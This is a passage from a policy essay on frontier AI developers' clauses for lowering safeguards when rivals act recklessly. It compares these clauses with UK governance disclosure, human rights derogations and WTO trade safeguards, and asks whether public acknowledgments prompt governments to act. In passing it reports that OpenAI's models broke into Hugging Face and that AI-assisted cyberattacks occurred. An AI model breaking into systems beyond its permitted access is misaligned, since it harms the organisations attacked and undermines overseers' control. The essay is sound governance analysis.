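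This is close to the effect supporters hope an acknowledgment requirement would have, and it occurs before the public hears anything. But the account comes from one insider at a company where many employees care about safety, and the decisions he described were fairly routine. The same argument might be less persuasive in a meeting about losing a major market to a rival.

Anthropic now relies more on public embarrassment of this kind. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company can miss without having to stop anything. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met one of them in October, almost three months early. The company had promised to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The potential embarrassment of missing a public target may have helped, but Anthropic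 had chosen a goal it thought achievable and judged the result itself.

Developers also sometimes hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei was prepared to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson says it was the release, as does Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, says it was pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

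Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to hold a model back even though it no longer had a general requirement to do so. This counts somewhat against critics who expected the company never to slow down after dropping its pledge. thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks may be too short to qualify.

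Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan. If investors reward caution, a developer gains less by lowering its safeguards than the deterrence argument assumes, and even mild public backlash might be enough to deter it. One day's trading can't establish that investors reward caution, particularly when the company published an essay and legislative proposals at the same time.

### How one announcement can lead to another

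An announcement also reaches rivals, some of which may have competitor clauses of their own. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all protect their models at level 10 on an invented scale. An outsider then releases an equally dangerous model protected at level 4.

| Developer | Starting level | Rival it cites | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | The outsider, at 4 | 5 |
| Birch | 10 | Alder, at 5 | 6 |
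| Cedar | 10 | Birch, at 6 | 7 |

Each company stays more protective than the one it cites, as OpenAI's clause requires, but their average falls from 10 to 6. It could fall further, because Cedar could later cite Alder or the outsider instead of Birch. If the outsider improved its protections, Alder would lose its excuse. If Alder then went back to 10, Birch and then Cedar would lose theirs. But OpenAI's clause doesn't require a developer to restore its safeguards, so the average could stay at 6 after the original danger had gone.

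Acknowledgments could speed this up. Birch might have struggled to confirm that Alder had weakened its safeguards, but Alder's own statement would confirm it. The announcements may also become less embarrassing each time, because later companies can say they are following industry practice. Suppose the audience cost is 150 for the first company to announce, 120 for the second and 90 for the third. Alder would gain 160 from weaker safeguards, Birch 125 and Cedar 100. Alder goes first, and the other two then gain by following. If Alder had stood to gain only 140, all three would have kept their safeguards. Even if Alder's reasons were sound, its announcement would still have lowered the audience cost of opportunistic use for the others.

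Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports Anthropic had introduced. thezvi expected the rewrite to leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky also took the risk seriously. One reason he gave for acting early was that a last-minute change would send a much worse signal.

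Developers copy each other's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which Anthropic counts as one of the policy's successes. There is less evidence that developers copy each other in lowering safeguards. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026, but this followed the Hugging Face break-in, and the response to that incident could easily have hidden any influence from Anthropic's rewrite.

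Even if other companies weakened their commitments, Anthropic's rewrite might not be the cause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, so Google DeepMind's view didn't depend on Anthropic's announcement.

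### Whether openness helps rivals hold firm

If Alder announces that it has lowered its safeguards, rivals don't have to follow. Birch could keep its own at 10 and advertise the difference to cautious customers, or offer to stay at 10 if Alder returns to that level. Birch can't do either if Alder acts in secret, and companies that suspect each other might lower their safeguards because of rumours.

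The prospect of rivals responding could also deter a developer from announcing first. Suppose 70 of the 100 that an opportunist would gain comes from being faster or cheaper than its rivals. If they quickly match its weaker safeguards, it loses that advantage and gains only 30. Even an audience cost of 60 would then deter it from announcing. But rivals can't match a change they don't know about, so lowering safeguards silently would still bring in the full 100. Detection is therefore even more important when rivals are likely to follow.

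Developers have shown some interest in coordinating. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI later proposed common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the aim was partly to protect companies that prioritise safety from a competitive disadvantage. If a company announced that it had fallen short of common standards like these, the others would have a definite basis for objecting.

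Such cooperation faces legal and political obstacles. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that coordination among the largest developers could count as restricting output under US antitrust law. Amodei has suggested an exemption for work on safety, while Lehane thinks the companies don't need one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories could use strict safety rules to preserve their lead.

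Karnofsky doubts that coordination is the main problem. He thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as a chance to catch up. Such a company wouldn't need Alder's announcement as an excuse and would have little reason to accept Birch's offer. Openness is more likely to help when other developers would prefer to keep their safeguards and mainly fear being the only ones to do so.

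## Evidence from other duties to announce and explain an exception

No developer has formally used a competitor clause, so the best evidence on how announcements affect behaviour comes from similar, older rules. British listed companies may depart from a governance code if they explain why. Governments may suspend some human rights in an emergency, or temporarily restrict imports, if they notify an international body. These rules differ mainly in what happens after the announcement. Investors judge a British company's explanation. Courts and a UN committee can review a suspension of rights, and governments that restrict imports may have to compensate their trading partners.

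### Comply or explain in British companies

The UK Corporate Governance Code describes good practice for company boards, such as not having the same person as chair and chief executive. Companies don't have to follow its detailed provisions, but the UK's Listing Rules require them to state in their annual reports which provisions they didn't follow, for how long, and why. This "comply or explain" rule requires more than OpenAI's one-line acknowledgment, which doesn't have to give reasons.

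Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 large non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight provisions of the UK corporate governance code, which covered 10,288 decisions by companies to comply or depart. The companies complied in 84.7% of them. In about 17% of the departures, or roughly 270 cases, they gave no explanation, although the code required one.

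The researchers called an explanation specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, and general if it did not. One company explained in 1998 that three new directors had joined within a year and that the board needed time to settle before choosing a senior independent director, which counted as specific. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", which counted as general. Out of ten departures, typically two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one. The count of genuine explanations is generous, because the researchers did not assess whether a specific reason made business sense.

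A developer that lowers its safeguards most resembles a company that used to comply and then stopped. Most companies that stopped complying gave no explanation. Arcot and colleagues found only one company in the whole sample that gave a specific, verifiable reason for a departure that was more than temporary.

They also tested whether investors paid attention. They compared companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations with companies that departed and gave a general explanation or none. Shares in the first group returned 5% a year more on average, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and share price relative to book value. If investors had read the explanations and sold shares in the second group, those shares would have fallen promptly and the two groups' later returns should have been similar. The researchers concluded that investors had mostly overlooked the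 difference. However, they did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, and the large gap may partly reflect other differences between the companies.

The supermarket chain Morrison ignored six of the eight provisions for years, with poor explanations or none, and shareholders apparently didn't object while profits were good. In July 2004, after buying a rival, it issued its first profit warning in 106 years. Having lost money, the shareholders then pressed it to comply with the provisions rather than explain itself better. It had no non-executive directors before this, and had appointed five by September 2005.

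The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for the code, reviews a random sample of 100 companies each year. Its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) reported 74 declared departures from the code in one sample and only four high-quality explanations. Sixteen companies admitted that their chair had not been independent when appointed, and none explained this satisfactorily. Some companies wrongly claimed full compliance.

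The best figures on silent departures concern a provision, new in 2018, that executives' pension contributions should match those of the workforce. Only 16% of the companies that had not aligned their pensions declared this. The FRC criticised them publicly, and a year later the share had risen to 43%, according to its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021). The number declaring a departure rose from 11 to 27, which implies that nearly 60 of the 100 companies departed silently in the first year and about 36 in the second. The FRC could find these departures by reading the companies' own annual reports, so even when a departure is easy to find, many companies will not mention it if they expect nobody to look, or expect little to happen if someone does.

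Companies came to follow the code more closely. In the study by Arcot and colleagues, average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. In the FRC's samples, the number of companies disclosing any departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025, according to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Some companies may have concealed departures, but much of the fall is probably real. Most companies in the 2020 sample had failed to align some or all of their executives' pensions, and by 2025 only three companies reported a departure from that provision. Investors helped, since a few companies said that more than 20% of votes had gone against their pay policy because of unaligned pensions.

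This is some support for the idea that a duty to explain deters departures, but it seems to deter justified departures too. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) says that some stakeholders have turned the code into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot depart. The FRC is still asking investors to read the explanations and judge them on their merits, twenty years after Arcot and colleagues first made the same complaint. Deterring justified departures may matter less for AI safety than for company boards, because a developer too embarrassed to use a justified exception will at least keep its safeguards.

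Under both the British rule and the AI clauses, a company can depart without anyone's approval. The British rule should work better, for four reasons. Hundreds of companies report on the same provisions, so a poor explanation stands out, whereas only about a dozen AI developers have frameworks and each wrote its own. Outsiders can check who sits on a board far more easily than how sensitive a misuse filter is. The FRC looks for undeclared departures every year. Shareholders can also vote against directors or their pay, which is a stronger penalty than embarrassment. Many British companies still departed silently or with a stock phrase, so a one-line acknowledgment by an AI developer is unlikely to be more informative.

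### Suspending human rights in an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend certain rights, such as the right not to be tortured. It must tell the other parties to the covenant, through the UN secretary-general, which obligations it has suspended and why, and it must notify them again when the suspension ends. A UN committee can review the suspension. The European and American human rights conventions have similar rules.

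In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss collected the notices that governments filed under these three treaties. They also had coders search the US State Department's annual human rights reports for emergencies, whether or not the government had declared one. This let them compare governments that filed a notice with governments that could have filed but didn't. They counted 1,193 cases from 1977 to 2007 in which a country that had joined a treaty had an emergency in a given year. Governments derogated in only about 20% of them. The rest were not all unannounced breaches, since a government can deal with an emergency without suspending rights.

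The statistical results imply that the odds of filing were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies as for other countries, and about twice as high for countries whose courts could overrule the executive. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think these governments file because voters and judges at home would otherwise punish them. A notice gives them time by presenting the suspension as necessary, temporary and lawful. A government that voters and judges can't punish has less reason to file, and may prefer to keep its repression hidden. The researchers found no sign that governments filed to reassure foreign aid donors or trading partners.

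The notices were more complete than British companies' explanations. On average, 89% of the notices filed in a year named the suspended rights and 86% gave an expected duration. The treaties require governments to report both facts, so prescribing what a notice must contain may help. But naming a right takes much less effort than justifying its suspension, and legal scholars have complained that some notices are too brief or too general to show what a government has suspended.

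A specific notice also gives other people terms they can enforce. If a government announces that it will restrict public assembly in one region for twelve months, anyone can check whether the restrictions spread to other regions or continue into a second year. After the September 2001 attacks, the United Kingdom derogated from the ban on arbitrary detention to hold foreign terrorism suspects. Britain's highest court, and later the European Court of Human Rights, ruled that the derogation was invalid because it applied only to foreigners.

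Governments still extended some exceptions for a very long time. When Hafner-Burton and colleagues were writing, Israel's derogation had been in place since 1991. They found that severe political violence predicted a long derogation, while democracy and strong courts did not reliably predict a short one. Five stable democracies with strong courts derogated year after year. Their theory implied that accountable governments would avoid this, and they concede that it doesn't fully explain these cases.

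The study shows which governments file notices, but not whether those governments show restraint. *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer, 2013) tested whether governments violated more rights during notified emergencies, including the rights they may never suspend. Autocracies did, while democracies showed no statistically significant change. Governments that filed notices therefore showed restraint mainly where they had other reasons to. This doesn't prove that notices are useless in democracies, because nobody can observe how the same government would have behaved without filing.

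*Pandemic Pass?*, a study of the notices that governments filed for COVID-19 measures, found that the pattern of who filed did not match the earlier finding about democracies. Guatemala filed 18 notices under the covenant and Peru filed 17. Such counts can mislead. Peru's constitution limits each state of emergency to sixty days, so the government must redeclare it and tends to file again, and Peru accounts for 264 of the 586 notices in the 2011 study. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined whether governments that were already weakening democracy abused the procedure, a question earlier research had not settled.

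A derogation resembles an AI competitor clause in that an outside event makes an obligation harder to keep, and whoever owes the obligation decides whether the event is serious enough to justify an exception. Lawyers and journalists can often discover arrests and bans on protest, though less easily in a repressive state, so these breaches are probably more visible than a weaker filter but less visible than a company's board. The main difference is that a derogation has a named recipient and a court may be able to strike it down. OpenAI's clause has no named recipient or court review, and its one-line acknowledgment would give outsiders no stated limits to enforce.

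If developers behave like governments, they will acknowledge a change only if their staff, customers or regulators would probably have found out anyway. A developer that nobody watches closely would say nothing, so counting acknowledgments could make the most accountable company look the most reckless.

### Temporary barriers to trade

Trade law attaches a higher price to its exception. The terminology is confusing here, because a "safeguard measure" in trade law is the exception itself: a temporary tariff or quota that protects a domestic industry from a surge in imports. Under the Agreement on Safeguards of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in force since 1995, a government that wants to impose one must:

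- investigate, and publish a report showing that increased imports have caused or threaten serious injury to the industry;
- notify a WTO committee when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act, and supply the evidence and the planned duration;
- consult the exporting countries and try to agree on compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods;
- end the measure within four years, or eight if a new investigation justifies an extension, and relax it gradually if it lasts more than a year.

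If the governments cannot agree on compensation, the exporting countries may raise their own barriers by an equivalent amount. They normally have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. They can also challenge the measure before a WTO panel, and if the panel finds that it breaks the rules, they no longer have to wait three years.

The steel tariffs that the United States imposed in March 2002 show how these parts work together. The tariffs were as high as 30%, and President George W. Bush planned to keep them for three years. The European Union, Japan and several other WTO members challenged them, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU was ready to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bush lifted the tariffs that December, more than a year early.

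He said the tariffs had served their purpose, and American companies that bought steel had been complaining about the cost, so the ruling and the threat may not have been the only reasons. But the timing makes it hard to believe they didn't matter. The review was also slow. The tariffs lasted about 20 months, and WTO rulings don't normally compensate anyone for harm already done. A dangerous AI model could do a great deal of damage in that time.

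An exception with demanding conditions also encourages governments to look for an easier one. Before 1995, they often avoided the formal procedure by persuading exporters to limit their own sales. In 1981, for example, Japan agreed to restrict its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The 1995 agreement banned such deals. Governments have since relied much more on anti-dumping duties, which target goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. A government that imposes these duties does not owe compensation and can aim them at particular countries. WTO members have imposed several thousand anti-dumping measures and only a few hundred safeguard measures. These counts exaggerate the preference for anti-dumping duties, because one complaint about cheap imports can lead to separate duties on several countries, but the preference is still clear.

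There is also evidence that allowing exceptions can encourage commitments. Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), found that countries able to use anti-dumping duties were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. They tried to account for countries adopting anti-dumping laws because they already planned to open their markets, though such corrections are never complete. If the same is true of AI, a developer that is allowed an exception may promise stronger safeguards. However, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, quoted by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, warns that an agreement with too much flexibility "loses its credibility and becomes irrelevant".

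Trade safeguards have little in common with the AI clauses beyond the idea of an exception that depends on what others do. Many of the WTO's more than 160 members have officials who watch for new barriers. Exporters notice a new tariff almost at once because it affects their sales, but people endangered by a weaker filter usually won't know that it has changed. OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct is a little like the finding of serious injury, but without a published report, compensation or a time limit. Even the WTO's system depends on its members' support. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. As a result, a government that loses before a panel can often prevent a final ruling by appealing.

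### What review adds to disclosure

The table compares the three exceptions with the developers' own promises. It leaves out any separate duties under AI law.

| Feature | UK governance code | Human rights derogation | Trade safeguard | AI competitor provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Hundreds of companies | Over 160 states | Over 160 WTO members | About a dozen developers have frameworks, and fewer have such provisions |
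| Can outsiders see an undeclared departure? | Usually, from the annual report | Often, but less so in repressive states | Almost always | Rarely |
| Who receives the notice? | Shareholders and the public | The UN secretary-general or a regional body | A WTO committee | The public |
| Who can review it? | The FRC, by sampling reports | Courts and treaty bodies | WTO panels | OpenAI's own leadership and board; at Anthropic, the board and its trust in some cases |
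| Time limit | None, but companies must explain again each year | The emergency | Four years, or eight if extended | None |
| Cost beyond embarrassment | Votes against directors or their pay | A court may overturn the measure | Compensation or retaliation | None specified |

These settings differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of review by comparing them. Steel tariffs are easier to see than detention policies, for example, and retaliation is possible only because countries trade with each other. The pension figures are better evidence because the provision stayed the same and the regulator drew both samples at random from similar companies. Far more companies admitted their departures after the FRC exposed the problem. Some companies may have needed time to understand a new provision, so the FRC may not have caused the whole increase. But companies already had a duty to disclose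 departures in the first year, and most of those that departed did not do so.

A disclosure rule without review therefore seems to produce fewer announcements than it requires, and many of those explain very little. Review appears to help by making it riskier to stay silent and by giving someone the job of comparing an announcement with the facts. The British court rulings on detention and the WTO ruling on steel also suggest that a reviewer can end an exception that its user wanted to keep.

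Review did much less to improve the reasons companies gave. The FRC has repeatedly criticised poor explanations and still found room for improvement (FRC, 2024). It is easier to check whether a company has declared a departure than to make it reveal its real motive. A reviewer of AI developers would probably be more useful for finding undeclared changes than for getting developers to write better acknowledgments.

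The trade record also suggests that reviewing only the formal uses of an exception can make unreviewed alternatives more attractive. If OpenAI had to submit only its uses of the competitor clause to an outside body, it would have more reason to count a rival's risk in its ordinary decisions about safeguards instead, much as governments turned to anti-dumping duties.

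## Does an acknowledgment work as an alarm to governments?

Even if having to announce a change doesn't deter developers from making it, the announcement might still be useful to governments. A developer controls only its own safeguards, so supporters of acknowledgment requirements hope that one company's public admission would prompt a government to use its power to require safeguards from every developer in its jurisdiction.

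### How the alarm would work

The idea that an acknowledgment could alert governments dates from 2023, when METR proposed such frameworks with Karnofsky's help. METR suggested that a careful developer might keep going if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The developer would then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. It would also help those authorities restrict all developers at once, including itself.

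Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. According to Williams and Freund, it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the exception and added the promise to make the case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic also hoped to raise the alarm each time a model crossed a capability threshold. According to its announcement of the rewritten policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company had planned to add the safeguards itself and then use its evidence about the model to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected that no single company could implement some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that by then the world would clearly see the danger.

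For an acknowledgment to work as an alarm, four things have to go right:

1. The message reaches an authority with the power to restrict developers.
2. It is informative, meaning that it gives officials a good reason to change their estimate of the risk.
3. The officials are willing to act.
4. They act before the harm occurs.

If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole alarm would work about 24% of the time.

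A public statement from a leading AI company would probably reach officials within hours, but they may not have the power to respond. The European Commission can order recalls, but California's attorney general has little to enforce if a developer makes valid use of an exception. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, which suggests that it has no clear power to do so now. Anthropic's old footnote promised to make a case to the US government, which would probably have had to pass a law before it could do much.

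### How far a warning should change an official's mind

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from frontier models is high. A developer then announces that it is lowering its safeguards and that the overall danger is serious. How far the official should update depends on how much more likely the developer is to make that statement when the risk is high than when it is low:

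odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if risk is high ÷ chance of the statement if risk is low)

A 20% chance that the risk is high is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If the developer is twice as likely to make the statement when the risk is high as when it is low, the statement raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the developer is ten times as likely to make it, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. The table also shows what the official should conclude if the developer stays silent.

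| Chance of a warning if risk is high | Chance of a warning if risk is low | Ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% | 4% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% | 17% |

An official who would restrict developers only if the chance of high risk were above 50% should not act on a warning with a ratio of 2, but should act on one with a ratio of 10. The last row describes a developer that rarely admits anything. Its warnings are very informative, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that risk is low. OpenAI's clause may be closest to this case, because the company can weaken its safeguards in many ways without having to acknowledge it.

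Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Two independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would together raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. But if the second speaker is only agreeing with the first, the estimate should stay near 33%, where the first statement left it. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed Amodei's call to slow down by 14 September 2026. These developers could judge from their own models, so their support added some evidence, but an official could reasonably count much of it as part of a single warning.

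Developers often don't know whether the risk is high, which makes their acknowledgments weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial because its ordinary tests had left the biological risk uncertain. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that takes precautions whenever it can't rule out danger will issue much the same warning whether or not the danger is real.

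Karnofsky came to think that the 2023 proposal had overestimated how much the world would learn from capability tests and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe. If he were writing it again, he would tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risks. That would make the acknowledgment more honest in ambiguous cases but less alarming.

### Warnings from companies that keep building

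An official who hears such a warning may wonder why the company is adding to the danger it describes. A competitor clause makes this problem unavoidable, because the developer announces a serious risk while relaxing its own protections. The developer can answer that the risk would remain if it alone stopped. But a company that privately thought the risk was small and wanted to save money would give the same answer.

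A pause would be more convincing than an acknowledgment because it is expensive for the developer. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and might have spurred governments to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which the company concludes that the risk is unacceptably high and still justifies deployment.

Karnofsky expected an early pause to backfire, partly because the leading company can most credibly propose that all companies stop, and a company that pauses may lose its lead. This reasonable point about bargaining also counts against the competitor clause as an alarm. A developer uses the clause when a rival has already reached a dangerous level of capability, and by then the developer may no longer be clearly ahead.

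Anthropic's delay of its next model in November 2026 was a signal that required more sacrifice than an essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic delayed the model's pre-training and also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at flagging misuse, which may explain why accounts of the delay differ. However, Anthropic's shares were trading 8.37% higher that day, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), so an official might wonder how much the company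 had sacrificed.

Critics also suspect that developers issue warnings to get regulation that suits them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complained that Amodei's proposals would let established companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut everyone else out. The essay was also Amodei's first major piece since Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion. A company that expects to profit from regulation has a reason to warn of danger even when the risk is low, so its warnings should carry less weight.

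The terms of Amodei's proposal partly answer the suspicion that Anthropic is seeking protection. Companies that followed the new federal rules would still be liable in ordinary civil lawsuits, and states could set stricter requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company seeking protection would more naturally ask for compliance to be a defence in court and for one national standard to override state rules. Authorities could also block Anthropic's own models.

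These terms make the charge less plausible but don't disprove it. A rich company can afford audits and lawsuits more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up, and the tighter export controls that Amodei wants would hold back Chinese competitors. But most startups don't train frontier models, so rules for frontier developers would affect far fewer of them than Le Pogam's complaint suggests.

### What governments did in 2026

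Of the statements governments have heard so far, Anthropic's February rewrite came closest to an acknowledgment. The company said openly that it could not keep the total risk low by itself. Karnofsky saw that regulators might conclude either that the companies' safety standards were empty talk and not worth turning into law, or that the companies could not manage without regulation.

No government appears to have adopted a measure in response. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act the next month, but legislators had passed the original bill in 2025. The Pentagon's unrelated dispute with Anthropic showed that parts of the government could act quickly when they wanted to.

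This was only a partial test of whether an acknowledgment works as an alarm to governments, because Karnofsky did not believe that existing systems posed a high catastrophic risk. Officials who missed the message were therefore not ignoring a claim of immediate danger.

AI company employees issued a letter of warning in July, the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anyone explaining the political activity that followed has to separate the letter's effects from those of the break-in.

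The order of events in September helps a little:

- On 10 September, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill that they might introduce as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace.
- By 14 September, the Senate negotiators' draft included a duty of care for AI companies, alongside the power to block models. It would also have overridden state AI laws.
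- On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Support for legislation was therefore growing before Amodei's essay, though the essay might have added to it. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations sent a letter to Senate leaders. They based their demands on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They called the developers' voluntary transparency a step forward, but wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signatories were campaigners, not legislators, but they presumably chose arguments they thought would persuade senators.

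Later that month Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council. The council can impose binding obligations on states, but the United States and China can each veto them. No binding measure appears to have followed.

President Trump was the main obstacle to AI regulation in Washington. Consensus was hard to reach in mid-September because he still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That month he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In November he told a summit in China that AI was "almost completely good", though it had some bad elements and people had to be careful with it. He also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China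 leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump almost certainly knew of the developers' warnings, but he preferred what he called "self-policing". In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that relies largely on internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation.

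The accord also shows how a government might respond to an acknowledgment without solving the problem. A developer that uses a competitor clause is telling officials that voluntary restraint has started to fail, but the accord also relies on voluntary restraint. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public could be at risk if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the talks to share good practice for testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Bessent said they had agreed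 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Neither government put this agreement in a written statement.

The incident channel could be useful if the reckless developer were Chinese, since American regulators would have no authority over it. But the channel is for serious incidents, and the United States might not think a company's weaker misuse filter qualified, or might not want to tell Beijing about it.

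The British government responded more warmly. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a dangerous tipping point and that he wanted a G20 agreement on keeping it under human control. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests advanced models. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

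AISI doesn't sell models or have competitors it could blame, so Burnham had less reason to discount its warning than a developer's. He could also point to the week before, when attackers using AI tools had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Some American legislators responded to the developers' warnings by asking for more than the developers wanted. In his second essay, also published on 30 November, Amodei rejected a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and promoted a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Another Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, shared an essay by Meta's chief AI officer,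 Alexandr Wang, and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

By early December, Congress had still not passed binding safety rules for frontier developers. The Associated Press expected Democrats to have a new opportunity to pass such rules when they took control of Congress in 2027, but to struggle to do so.

### Warnings or incidents?

The February warning came without a major incident and produced no visible policy. The warnings in September and November came after break-ins and cyberattacks, and governments responded with draft bills, a voluntary accord and diplomatic plans. This suggests that incidents prompt governments to act more than warnings do.

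Incidents are also better evidence than a company's statement. If a model breaks into a company's systems, officials know it is capable of doing so, whatever its developer hopes to gain from regulation. In the calculation above, an official might give a serious break-in a ratio of 10 or more, compared with 2 for a company's statement.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. Models became more capable and public concern grew during 2026, so officials might have taken the same warning more seriously in November than in February even without any incidents. Earlier warnings may also have helped officials understand the incidents when they happened. Many of the responses were also weak. Neither the accord nor the plan for a G20 agreement forces a developer to keep its safeguards.

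An acknowledgment is meant to alert officials before a disaster happens. If governments mostly react to damage, it may do more to help them understand a disaster than to prevent one.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

Governments were slow to act even when they were interested. Congress enacted no federal safety law in the 85 days between Gold's report on 10 September and the Associated Press report on 4 December. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Several competitors could therefore build something similar while Congress debates one company's dangerous model. Burnham is aiming for a G20 agreement by November 2027, but he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act.

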